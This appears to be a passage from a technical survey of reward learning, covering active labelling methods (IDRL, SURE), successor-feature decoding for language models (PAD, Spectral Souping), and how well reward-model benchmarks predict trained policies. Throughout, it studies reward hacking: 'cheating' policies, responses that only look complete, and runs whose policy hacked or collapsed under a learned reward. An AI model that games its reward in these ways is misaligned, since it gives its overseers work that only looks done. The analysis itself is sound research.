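In the three-state example, state A does not affect the difference between working and cheating. Assume again that the uncertainty about each state's reward is 1/(n + 1) after n labels, with the same 20 labels as before. About 18% of the rewards drawn from the distribution then make cheating the best policy, so cheating soon becomes a candidate. One label in C cuts the variance of the difference between working and cheating by almost half, whereas a label in B hardly changes it. IDRL therefore labels C straight away, which is the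 better choice for checking a learned reward. When the reward is a linear combination of the features, successor features could replace the visit frequencies that Lindner and colleagues estimate from sampled runs.

In two simulated corridors where a robot has to stop at a goal, IDRL's policies had an average regret of 2.4 and 2.2 after 20 queries, in the tasks' own units, compared with 11.8 and 15 for the best competing method. The learned rewards were not necessarily more accurate overall, so the improvement came from asking about the right states. On eight standard control tasks, IDRL learned faster on average from comparisons of short clips, but it did worse than random selection on a few, including HalfCheetah, a running robot. It also took about four times as long to run. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward learned this way for one environment may not suit another.

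Some methods for language models choose the comparisons that are most informative about the reward model's weights, as Liu and colleagues describe in their review of learning from human feedback. In these comparisons, the responses have very different features and the outcome is hard to predict. This criterion doesn't account for how often a trained policy would produce such responses.

### How many labels SURE needed

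Zhang and colleagues first tested SURE in small worlds that satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, with 32 or 48 states, four actions and eight known features. In the larger world, SURE needed 12 labels to reach 95% of the return available with all 4,096, while random selection needed 132. Choosing by the exact gain took the same number of labels as SURE at every threshold. But all the reported counts equal four plus a power of two, which suggests that the tests used a coarse grid of label budgets and may have missed small differences between the two rules. Twelve labels is close to the minimum, since eight well-chosen, noiseless labels are enough to determine the eight feature weights.

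The main experiments used learned features and four larger tasks: a pair of connected rooms, a medium maze, a large maze, and HalfCheetah. Every method started with labels for 64 random states, added 64 labels at a time, and used the same reward model and policy learner. The table gives the percentage of states each method had to label to reach 80% and 95% of the return achieved with all states labelled, based on 50 trials. "One-step guidance" is a rule from Chaudhari and colleagues that favours the immediate predecessors of high-value states.

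| | Medium maze, 80% | Medium maze, 95% | Large maze, 80% | Large maze, 95% | HalfCheetah, 80% | HalfCheetah, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SURE | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| IDRL | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 2.20 | 6.18 |
| Reachability (ρ) alone | 0.06 | 1.46 | 0.16 | 2.51 | 0.32 | 4.10 |
| Uncertainty alone | 0.50 | 1.96 | 2.12 | 2.79 | 0.31 | 2.49 |
| One-step guidance | 0.94 | 1.74 | 2.42 | 3.28 | 0.31 | 6.64 |
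| Random | 1.22 | 2.25 | 2.38 | 2.88 | 0.36 | 7.06 |

In the large maze, 0.15% of the roughly 4 million transitions is about 6,000 labels, while random selection needed about 115,000. In the two connected rooms, SURE reached the 95% level with 3.17% of the states labelled, again fewer than any other method. On HalfCheetah, most methods reached the 80% level equally fast, and SURE's advantage appeared only above that level. IDRL did badly there, as it had in its authors' own tests, but Zhang and colleagues also had to replace its sampled runs with estimates from the fixed data, which put it at a disadvantage.

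Comparing SURE with each factor alone explains much of the result. In the medium maze, reachability alone reached 80% nearly as fast as SURE but needed seven times as many labels to reach 95%. Zhang and colleagues also mapped the exact gain across a maze for two sets of existing labels. The most useful new labels lay along the route to the goal, where reachability was high, if the existing ones were spread widely, and in unexplored areas, where uncertainty was high, if they were bunched. SURE's choices overlapped well with the exact gain in both cases.

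SURE also beat random selection with two other policy learners, which needed between 4.4 and 13.7 times fewer labels with SURE to reach 90%. In the large maze, SURE used about 30 times fewer labels than random selection but took about 20 times as much computation. Every label in these experiments was the simulator's exact reward, so the results don't show how well SURE works when people make labeling errors.

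### Wrong values and shared features

If the current reward model is wrong about which states are valuable, SURE looks for routes to the wrong targets. Pessimism makes this worse for good states that nobody has labelled, because their estimated reward is 0, so they are unlikely to become targets. Chaudhari and colleagues found that value estimates were largely inaccurate when labels were few. The same problem may explain why reachability alone progressed slowly from 80% to 95%.

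SURE has two safeguards, the uncertainty factor and the 10% share for the data's own distribution. Let κ here be the smallest number such that, in every feature direction, the best policy's average squared feature is at most κ times the average under ρ. The 10% share guarantees that κ is at most ten times what it would be under the data's distribution alone. If the data don't cover a direction that the best policy uses, κ is infinite and no choice of labels will help.

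When the learner chooses B labels by the exact gain for one fixed distribution, the reward term in the bound is at most 2α√(2κm/B), where m is the number of independent feature directions. With eight directions, κ = 1 and 100 labels, this is 0.8α, which is too large to be very useful in practice. The bound also doesn't strictly apply to SURE, which changes ρ in every round and uses an approximate score. The evidence that SURE recovers from bad value estimates is therefore mainly experimental. Increasing the number of initial random labels from 64 to 400 raised the total needed for 80% only slightly, from 0.060% to 0.067% in the large maze and from 0.30% to 0.36% on HalfCheetah. A harder test would start with labels all taken from one misleading region.

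The theorem also assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in the features. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) notes that any finite table qualifies if each state-action pair has its own feature. With fewer features, the assumption can fail. Suppose B and C share a feature and the learner has 18 labels in B and none in C. The regression predicts 0.95 for both states, and with α = 1 the pessimistic reward is 0.72 for both. The true reward in C is 0, so the pessimistic reward is far too high in the state with no labels. SURE would not give C priority over B, because σ and ψ are the same for both states. *Misspecified Q-Learning with Sparse Linear Function Approximation* (2024) recounts a result that even slightly wrong linear features can make the number of sampled runs needed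 to find a good policy grow exponentially with the number of features.

Neural reward models add the problem of estimating σ. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ways to do this and suggests that most earlier work would have benefited from starting with a network already tuned for reward modelling.

### Labels for training and labels for a test

Labels that are good for training a reward model can be bad for measuring its accuracy. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, point out that testing a model on the cases where it is least certain will probably overestimate its average error, because those cases tend to be harder. They correct for this by drawing each case with a known probability and giving unlikely draws more weight. With this correction, they needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing on simple image data sets, and about half as many on a harder one.

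Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) prove in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* that the correction works fully only if every unlabelled case has some chance of selection. SURE always selects the transitions with the highest scores, so the others have no chance in that round. Its labels therefore cannot give an unbiased estimate of the reward model's error, or of the correlation with the trusted reward that the chi-squared bound requires. Farquhar and colleagues suggest choosing a case at random with some small probability, which would give every transition a chance of selection. The evaluator would still need separate labels for the test, because SURE has already fitted its model to the labels it chose.

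For a finished reward, an evaluator usually wants to estimate the error in a policy's return, Σ d(s) [R̂(s) − R(s)]. It is most efficient to sample states in proportion to d(s) |R̂(s) − R(s)|. For the cheating policy, every draw would be state C, and a single label would give the correct error of 1.08. An evaluator doesn't know the reward errors in advance, but could combine the policy's occupancy measure with a rough guess at the size of the errors, and give every state a minimum probability of being sampled. This approach follows from importance sampling theory, but none of these papers tests it on a learned reward. The guess should affect only which states the evaluator labels, because in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), a method that estimated the error from a second model's predictions had a persistent bias.

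*Value Alignment Verification* (2020) instead tests the agent's behaviour. It proves that two specially built environments are enough to establish that a perfectly rational agent's reward is close to the tester's. The test requires that the tester can build any environment and already knows the correct reward in every state.

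## Successor features in language models: PAD and Spectral Souping

The evidence so far comes mostly from mazes, games and simulated robots. Two systems, PAD and Spectral Souping, apply the algebra of successor features to language models. Both adapt a model to different users' preferences without training a new policy for each user. To do this, they must predict how a change in the reward affects behaviour.

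### Text generation as a decision process

In the token-level decision process, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The language model is the policy, and the process stops when the model produces an end marker. A reward model that scores whole responses gives a reward of 0 at every token except the last. Because every response ends, there is usually no discount, and the values below are plain sums without the factor 1 − γ.

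For a given policy, the value of an unfinished response is the average score of the completed responses the policy would produce from it. If the score is a weighted sum of features, φ·w, the successor features ψ(s, a) are the average features of those completed responses.

Training usually includes a penalty of strength τ for moving away from a reference model. With Q and V now including the cost of this penalty at later tokens, the best policy is

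π\*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/τ)

where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s′). Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, take logarithms and obtain

τ log[π\*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the reward after potential shaping, with V as the potential. The log-ratio of an optimal model to its reference therefore gives each token's reward only up to shaping, but summing the log-ratios over each whole response correctly ranks responses to the same prompt.

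### Linear rewards over text

Most reward models already have the linear form that successor features require. A language model converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers called its hidden representation. A final layer then multiplies these numbers by fixed weights and adds the results to get the score.

Work on personalisation applies the same structure to many users. *LoRe* (2025) learns a small set of reward directions on top of a frozen reward model and gives each user a short list of weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) chooses which questions to ask a new user so that a few answers determine the weights. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that such methods are unreliable because they estimate each user's weights in isolation and without measuring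 uncertainty. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates users' shared preferences from their differences and aims to predict their choices more accurately.

All four score finished responses, so they supply φ and w but not ψ, which would predict the features an unfinished response will end up with.

### How PAD replaces the future with the past

*PAD* (Personalized Alignment at Decoding-time; Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) appeared at ICLR in 2025. The method leaves the language model unchanged and adds a score to each candidate token as the model writes. It starts from a reward w·φ(s, a), where w represents the user's preferences. The corresponding value is w·ψ(s, a), where ψ denotes the successor features.

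To compute ψ, they take the features from log-probability ratios between a trained model and its reference, and assume that the reward arrives only at the last token. Adding up the equation of Rafailov and colleagues from the first token to token t then gives, before the end of the response,

τ Σᵢ₌₁ᵗ log[π\*(aᵢ|sᵢ)/π_ref(aᵢ|sᵢ)] = V(sₜ₊₁) − V(s₁)

Since Q(sₜ, aₜ) = V(sₜ₊₁), the future value equals V(s₁) plus a sum over the tokens already written. This works because an optimal model's probabilities reflect everything that can follow. If the model is not optimal for the given reward, the sum only scores past tokens.

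During generation, PAD doesn't need the sum, because all candidates for the next token share the same past. It takes the ten tokens that the base model π_LM considers most likely and picks the one with the highest

log π_LM(a|s) + β w·log[π̂(a|s)/π̂_ref(a|s)]

where π̂ is the trained model and β sets the strength of the steering. The quantity that PAD implements is therefore a score for one candidate token, not a successor feature. At best, it estimates the token's advantage. If the log-ratio is the feature φ, as the decoding formula implies, a real successor feature would also include the expected ratios of all later tokens. PAD neither estimates these nor compares any prediction with the text that follows.

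*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (2025) takes the alternative approach of training a network to predict the value of an unfinished response, then generating several continuations and keeping those with the highest predicted values. Such a network predicts future reward directly, but only for the reward used in training. Getting useful results from the network can also be difficult. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) trained a value function for a similar method on 10,000 prompts with 10 scored responses each. The method failed to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct across several reward models, data set sizes and network designs, although it had worked on responses from another model.

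### Why changing the weights can choose the wrong token

PAD assumes that the log-probabilities for a new user are a weighted sum of fixed features, which is generally false because the best way to continue a response depends on the reward.

Suppose a user values helpfulness and humour equally, and the reference model is equally likely to begin a response with a neutral or a playful opening. The neutral opening leads with equal probability to a serious answer, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for humour, or a joke, which scores 0 for helpfulness and 1 for humour. The playful opening always leads to a witty explanation that scores 0.7 on both. Let τ be 0.1. A policy trained only on helpfulness chooses the neutral opening about 10 times as often as the playful one, because it can then write the serious answer. A policy trained only on humour does the same, because it can then tell the joke.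 Averaging the two policies' log-ratios therefore also favours the neutral opening by about 10 to 1. But this user would rate the serious answer or the joke at 0.5 and the witty explanation at 0.7, so the optimal policy chooses the playful opening about 7 times as often as the neutral one.

The averaged ratios still rank the witty explanation highest when summed over whole responses. But the drawback of the neutral opening appears only at the next step, after the system has committed to it. A score that is correct for every finished response can therefore still lead the system to generate a worse one.

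PAD trains one shared network instead of separate policies, so the example does not describe it exactly. Chen and colleagues first hold w at 1 and train the network on comparisons from about 225,000 data items. They then freeze the network and train a small layer that converts a description of the user's preferences into w. The training prompts also contain the preferences as text, so the features may change with the user too. *CARD* (2026), which uses PAD as its main baseline for steering during generation, implements w and φ as lists of 4,096 numbers.

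Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, show that a model can score responses accurately yet fail to generate correct ones. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to distinguish correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The model's log-ratios ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, but it did not generate a single correct cycle. They also prove that log-ratios can separate correct from incorrect responses by a fixed margin while the probability of a correct response rises by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts tiny can stay tiny.

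Razin and colleagues also compared log-ratio rewards with the usual linear layer on six language models. The log-ratio rewards were less robust to paraphrasing and translation, because they depend more on the particular tokens in a response. They did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code. Sensitivity to wording is a serious drawback in an evaluator, because optimisation can change the wording of a response without changing its quality.

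### What PAD achieved

Chen and colleagues tested PAD on Llama-3-8B with three preferences: helpful, harmless and humorous. The table gives the average score from three public reward models, and how often GPT-4 preferred a method's response over the base model's. Personalized soups merges policies trained on separate preferences, preference prompting states the preference in the prompt, and MetaAligner uses another model to revise the response.

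| | Reward score, P-Soups prompts | GPT-4 win rate, P-Soups prompts | Reward score, HelpSteer2 prompts | GPT-4 win rate, HelpSteer2 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.32 | – | 0.17 | – |
| Personalized soups | −0.09 | 81% | 0.09 | 68% |
| Preference prompting, one preference | 0.30 | 78% | 0.33 | 75% |
| MetaAligner, one preference | 0.21 | 77% | 0.34 | 73% |
| PAD, one preference | 1.28 | 84% | 1.19 | 80% |
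| PAD, all three at once | 0.85 | 78% | 0.70 | 69% |

PAD had the highest averages, but about 84% of its gain in reward score on the P-Soups prompts came from humour, where the base model scored −0.93 and PAD scored 1.50. When PAD pursued all three preferences on the HelpSteer2 prompts, GPT-4 preferred its responses for helpfulness only 43% of the time. PAD's gains over stating the preference in the prompt were also smaller when GPT-4 judged the responses than when the reward models scored them.

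PAD also beat preference prompting and MetaAligner on eight combinations of preferences outside the training set, such as expert and creative. It worked with four other base models without retraining. Generation took about twice as long as usual (256 seconds instead of 120) and used about twice the memory.

Steering each token raised the humour score much more than choosing among finished responses. When Chen and colleagues generated ten complete responses and kept the one with the highest PAD score, the humour score rose from −0.92 to −0.78, while token-by-token steering raised it to 0.82. But stronger steering eventually lowered the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Rafailov and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they searched for the most probable summaries under a preference-trained model. Keeping five candidates during the search improved the win rate by 10–15%, but keeping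 more produced much longer summaries that won less often.

### Spectral Souping: two assumptions and a lemma

*Spectral Souping* (Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) takes the features from the reference model itself. The group, at Google DeepMind and Google Research, includes Barreto, who helped introduce successor features. Let h(s) be the reference model's hidden representation of a text s. The model already computes its token probabilities from the dot product of h(s) with a vector for each token.

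Chow and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that any reward in the language process is linear in these features, so r(s, a) = h(s, a)·u for some weights u, where h(s, a) represents the text after adding token a. The second, called L-step decodability, is that the distribution of what follows depends only on the most recent L steps. They justify this by noting that a language model can process only a limited length of text at once. If that length covers the whole conversation, the assumption is trivially true.

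Their lemma concludes that the optimal Q-function for such a reward is also linear in the same features:

Q(s, a) = h(s, a)·v

The vector v depends on the reward, the reference model and τ, but not on the text. Unlike ψ, h describes only the present text, and v contains all the information about the future. Each new reward therefore needs a new v, and the lemma gives no way to calculate v from u without training, so it does not provide zero-shot policy evaluation.

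Taken literally, the first assumption is too strong. If every function of the text is linear in h, then so is Q, which leaves nothing to prove. The literal assumption would also require as many features as there are texts. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10 billion two-token texts, while a language model has a few thousand features. If only the rewards of interest are linear in h, the proof has a gap. It replaces an average of exponentials over possible continuations with the exponential of a single linear function, without showing that such a function exists. For one feature h, the logarithm of the average of eʰ and e⁻ʰ is 0 at h = 0 and 0.43 at h = 1 and h = −1, which no linear function can match.

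### The performance bound

Spectral Souping combines K specialised policies, each trained on one preference, using weights λ:

π̃(a|s) ∝ π_ref(a|s) exp(Σₖ λₖ Qₖ(s, a)/τ′), with τ Σ|λₖ| ≤ τ′

where τ′ controls the overall strength of the mixture. If the user's reward is Σ wₖrₖ, with weights that are non-negative and sum to one, the theorem bounds the mixture's shortfall against the best policy for that user, with the penalty included in both values:

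shortfall ≤ S ‖Σ uₖ(wₖ − |λₖ|/Σ|λⱼ|)‖ + (τ²/τ′) Σ Δₖ max(0, −λₖ) + H ‖v_w − (τ/τ′) Σ λₖvₖ‖

S is the total length of the feature vectors over a response, averaged under an unfavourable policy. H is the average length of the feature vector for the reference model's next token. Δₖ grows as policy k departs from the reference model. The three terms measure the mismatch between the user's weights and the mixture's, the penalty for negative weights, and the error in representing the user's optimal Q-function.

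Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not tight, because the other two terms can be nonzero even when the representation error is zero. This conflicts with their introduction, where they promise performance arbitrarily close to that of a policy trained for the user.

In the example of the two openings, equal positive weights make the first two terms zero but favour the neutral opening. Negative weights on both policies would favour the playful opening, as the user's reward requires. The theorem concerns the weights that give the highest penalised return, which are negative in this example. But the algorithm fits its weights to comparisons between whole responses, which give positive weights here because the witty explanation has the highest total score.

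### How Spectral Souping works in practice

Chow and colleagues train each specialised policy on pairs of responses ranked by one preference. For a new user, they calculate each policy's summed log-ratios on the responses the user has compared, and fit λ by logistic regression. They can then mix the policies' outputs directly, or draw tokens from the reference model and reject some.

The lemma assumes fixed features and adjusts only the last layer, but in the implementation Chow and colleagues also adapt the intermediate layers, which changes the features for each policy. They tested the method with Gemma 3 models in three settings.

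| | UltraFeedback | Image generation | Sleep coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised policies | 30 | 32 | 15 |
| Who stands in for new users | Public reward models | Learned models of user satisfaction | Gemini 1.5 Flash with scoring rubrics |
| Performance relative to training for each user | 83% | 88% | 72% |
| Number of policies below which performance dropped sharply | 7 | 5 | 13 |

Chow and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with scored responses, to keep only examples on which the preferences conflicted. In the image task, a system wrote prompts for an image generator over five turns. The sleep-coaching conversations used profiles of 68 real people, but language models played the users.

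Spectral Souping adapted better than personalized soups and PAD in all three settings. It also beat PAD-SF, a variant inspired by successor features that uses a learned scorer to re-weight the policies' outputs. This comparison favours mixing Q-functions for personalisation, but it does not measure how accurately either method predicts future features. Chow and colleagues do not calculate the theorem's bound for the trained models, so the percentages do not confirm the theorem, contrary to their suggestion.

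### Using the features to check a reward model

Neither system tests whether the reward is right. PAD takes a description of the user's preferences as input, and Spectral Souping learns weights that reproduce the user's choices. In UltraFeedback, those choices come from reward models that Chow and colleagues treat as correct. If such a reward model overrates responses that only look helpful, a mixture that matches its choices will repeat the mistake and still score well.

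The PAD experiments contain some evidence that reward models can be wrong. The reward models scored Personalized soups below the base model on average, yet GPT-4 preferred Personalized soups 81% of the time. When PAD steered Llama-2-7B-chat, the humour score fell from 1.38 to 1.08, but GPT-4 preferred the new responses for humour 56% of the time. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reward models are sometimes unreliable, but they do not investigate whether the reward models or GPT-4 was right.

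An evaluation of a learned reward based on these features would need to measure four things:

1. How well a weighted sum of the features reproduces the trusted reward, including on responses from a policy trained on the learned reward.
2. How accurately ψ predicts the features of finished responses. The evaluator can check this by having the policy complete the same unfinished text many times.
3. Whether the values calculated from ψ rank known policies in the same order as trusted scores of their actual responses.
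4. How much trusted return a policy loses when trained on the learned reward.

The reward model's hidden representation is a convenient choice of features because the model's last layer gives the weights exactly. But the trusted reward can still have a span error, for example if the representation does not distinguish a completed task from one that only looks complete. When the trusted reward is a stronger reward model, the evaluator could combine the features of both models, which would make both rewards exactly linear in the combined features. With just two rewards, though, training two ordinary value functions would be simpler.

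Successor features would save more work when many rewards share one set of features, as in *LoRe*. Predicting the finished response's features once would then be enough to compute an unfinished response's value for every user. To estimate values from the prompt alone, it is easier to sample responses and score them.

No one appears to have published such an evaluation of a reward model for text. Liu and colleagues relate the linear variant of their worst-case method for correlated proxies to successor features, and *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* uses successor features to choose which rewards to label. Both papers tested their methods in simulated environments, where the true reward was available for every state.

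## Occupancy measures over text and agent trajectories

When a language model writes one response to a prompt, its occupancy measure has a simple, exact formula, but the measure is of little use to an evaluator because the model never visits the same state twice. Occupancy is more useful when the model acts as an agent and changes files, web pages or other things that appear in many runs.

### The prefix tree

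In the token-level decision process, the model can reach a given prefix (the prompt plus the text so far) in only one way, by writing exactly those tokens in that order, and every further token takes it to a new state. The possible responses to a prompt therefore form a tree, and the occupancy of a prefix after t tokens is its probability times a discount:

d = (1 − γ) γᵗ π(a₁|s₁) π(a₂|s₂) … π(aₜ|sₜ)

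With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. If a model gives each token it picks a probability of one half, any particular response of that length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, and a billion samples would almost certainly contain no repeats. A tabular successor representation would therefore have to estimate nearly every row from a single visit. Two prefixes that differ only by a synonym would share no data unless features group them. In a forward-backward representation, the same problem appears as a rank limit, because a code of a few hundred numbers cannot represent every reward over so many texts.

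The reward usually comes only at the end, which makes occupancy even less useful. Without a discount, the sum Σ d R reduces to

J = Σ π(y|x) r(x, y)

over the responses y to a prompt x. This is the average score of the model's responses, which an evaluator can estimate by sampling.

In the tree, the discount cancels when we divide one policy's occupancy of a prefix by another's, so the density ratio of the prefix is the product of the ratios of its token probabilities. Anyone with access to both models' probabilities can compute it exactly, without training a discriminator or a successor measure.

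### Penalties on single responses

Laidlaw and colleagues use this structure to work out when penalising changes in actions is the same as penalising changes in occupancy. If a whole response counts as one action, the two penalties are equal for any f-divergence, a family of measures that includes KL and chi-squared. If each token is an action, their proof covers only KL. The KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so contributions from successive tokens add, whereas chi-squared contributions multiply. Suppose two policies differ at each token by a chi-squared divergence of 0.05, independently of the other tokens. After 100 tokens, the KL divergence between their responses is about 2.5, but the chi-squared divergence is 1.05¹⁰⁰ − 1, or about 130.

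Because of this equivalence, the language-model experiment compares chi-squared with KL but doesn't compare actions with occupancy. The policy was a fine-tuned model with 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy was a reward model with only 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion parameters supplied the "true" reward. The table gives median scores over five training runs at the best penalty weight, the number of penalty weights that beat the base model, and the win rate against the base model as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

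| | Median "true" reward | Weights that beat the base model | Median win rate (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 16.37 | – | – |
| No penalty | 9.16 | – | – |
| KL penalty | 16.81 | 2 of 9 | 51.5% (11.9–53.8%) |
| Chi-squared penalty | 16.94 | 5 of 9 | 52.8% (52.0–54.0%) |

Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the difference of 0.13 between them is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across KL runs. Chi-squared has a clearer advantage in being less sensitive to the penalty weight. It beat the base model over a hundredfold range of weights, while KL did so over a threefold range. One of the five KL runs also hacked the reward even at the best weight, which explains the win rate of 11.9%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a comparison policy on the large reward model, which served as the trusted reward, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough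 optimisation.

### Sampling responses and scoring them

For a language model, running the policy means sampling responses, which the evaluator can score with both rewards. The precision of the average score depends on the number of samples and the spread of the scores, not on the number of possible texts. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, 400 responses give an average with a standard error of 0.05. Generating text is usually safe and fast, so the main reasons for preferring successor features to real runs do not apply.

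An evaluator can also use stored responses to estimate the value of some policies that nobody has trained. For a policy that writes 16 responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward, the evaluator picks the response with the highest learned reward from 16 stored ones and looks up its trusted score. For the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength τ, the evaluator averages the trusted scores of the stored responses to each prompt, weighting each response by e^(r̂/τ), where r̂ is its learned score.

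A similar shortcut works for the common method of training a model to imitate only the responses that meet some criterion. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, points out that in a deterministic setting such as text, exact imitation reproduces the occupancy of the successful responses. The evaluator can therefore filter stored responses by the learned reward and average the trusted scores of those that remain. Suppose 2% of a model's responses look finished but are not, like state C in the three-state example, and the filter keeps learned scores above 1. Only the bad responses remain, and their average trusted score is 0. The evaluator must filter each prompt's responses separately, because filtering a mixed collection also favours easy prompts, and training does not change which prompts the policy receives.

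These calculations become unreliable when the new policy moves far from the stored responses. At a chi-squared divergence of 130, re-weighting 10,000 stored responses gives about as much information as sampling 76 from the new policy. The rare responses that optimisation favours may not be in the stored sample. To find them, the evaluator has to train a policy on the learned reward and sample from it.

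### How well benchmarks predict the trained policy

Developers seldom run that test for every reward model, because training is expensive. They usually rely on benchmark accuracy, the share of test prompts on which the reward model prefers the better response. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the discrepancy between this accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

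Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report the largest comparison, in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, and on most of them the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four. They also generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven other evaluations and selected the response that each of 113 reward models scored highest. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected responses.

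When Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 reward models, the benchmark was much less informative. Low scores roughly predicted poor policies, but reward models scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Policy performance dropped sharply if the reward model came from a different parent model than the policy or was trained on different prompts, even when the reward model's benchmark score was near the top. Malik and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which would hide a later collapse.

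Part of the difference may come from how far each procedure can move the policy. Choosing the best of 16 responses makes any given response at most 16 times as likely, whereas reinforcement learning has no such limit. A fault that affects one response in 10,000 can therefore affect at most 16 in 10,000 after best-of-16 selection.

Other benchmarks have predicted policy performance better. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variance in the policies' performance, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark.

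Two reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy and train very different policies. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write out their reasons before giving a verdict. The models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, scored within one point of each other on three benchmarks. When each was used to train the same policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

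Lai and colleagues then also required a verdict's reasons to match a reference explanation. On HelpSteer3, a benchmark of human preferences, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts failed this check, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

| Test of the reward model | How the reward was used | Reward models | Relation to the policy's performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 responses | 113 | r = 0.87 |
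| RewardBench 2 | Reinforcement learning | 17 | Flat between scores of 49.8 and 68.5 |
| M-RewardBench | Reinforcement learning | 17 | r² below 0.1 |
| CARE | Reinforcement learning | 17 | r² above 0.6 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts only | Reinforcement learning | 7 | r = 0.37 |
| HelpSteer3, verdicts and reasons | Reinforcement learning | 7 | r = 0.95 |

The last two rows overstate the contrast, because there are only seven points and the collapse with RRM-32B has a large influence on the result. Without that model, the published scores give correlations of 0.81 for verdicts alone and 0.90 when reasons count too. Gemini 3 Pro also prepared the reference explanations and judged the matches, so the check measures agreement with one model's reasoning.

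### Comparing responses by their features

Features can group texts that share no prefix. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, describe each response with eight numbers: its length, its topic proportions, and another language model's scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their method, PARED, uses these numbers, their squares and their pairwise products to train a logistic discriminator that separates expert demonstrations from the policy's responses. The reward is the logarithm of the discriminator's probability that a response is a demonstration. PARED refits the discriminator as the policy changes.

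This discriminator is generally too simple to recover the exact density ratio, but if the best discriminator of this form does no better than chance, the demonstrations and the policy's responses have the same average features, squares and products. Any reward that is a quadratic function of the eight numbers then gives both the same return.

In the experiments, GPT-5.1 wrote the demonstrations, some for adults and some for children. The discriminator scored a new demonstration higher than a response from another model 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it chose the best of 16 responses from that model, its choice beat a random one in only 58% of the comparisons that had a winner. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for the choice to matter much.

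Training a policy on the reward worked better. A 3-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on 4,000 demonstrations beat the original model 79.0% of the time. Further training with PARED to match the demonstrations' features raised this to 85.8%. Training instead to maximise the average of two of those features, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores, lowered it from 79.0% to 73.8%.

An evaluator could train the same kind of discriminator to separate a starting policy's responses from those of a policy trained on a learned reward. The discriminator's coefficients would show which features had changed, though Wiliński and colleagues do not test this use. The discriminator would miss any fault that leaves all eight feature values unchanged. Wiliński and colleagues note that using only a few features does not prevent over-optimisation, and they identified response length as a shortcut in their experiments.

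### Token rewards recovered from demonstrations

Instead of grouping texts, one can try to replace the single score at the end with a reward for every token. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, show that ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. In this view, the logarithm of each token's probability is a reward plus potential shaping. Using these logarithms directly would favour short responses, because they are never positive. Li and colleagues therefore subtract the values from a checkpoint halfway through fine-tuning:

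r̂(s, a) = log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

On the prefix tree, the running total of these rewards is the log density ratio between the two checkpoints. A response's total score therefore measures how much more likely the response became over the second half of fine-tuning.

In one example, Li and colleagues altered a correct calculation of overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The wrong digit received a low reward, while the rewards of most other tokens hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on these rewards outperformed fine-tuning alone for four base models and four evaluations of instruction following.

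Rewards for single tokens help locate a mistake, but they do not make the total score more trustworthy. If the demonstrators consistently make an error, fine-tuning makes that error more likely and raises its reward. Li and colleagues prove that a gain of m under r̂ raises the real return by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. With 100 tokens and errors of up to 0.01, this bound guarantees a real improvement only when the gain under r̂ exceeds 2.

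A second theorem bounds the error of the recovered reward by the error in the policy's occupancy. Evaluators need such a bound, but this one requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, while the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty. The proof also assumes that the fitted policy can match the demonstrations exactly. Under such a penalty, an exact match is possible only if the demonstrations are already optimal for the reward with the smallest penalty.

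### Agents that return to the same states

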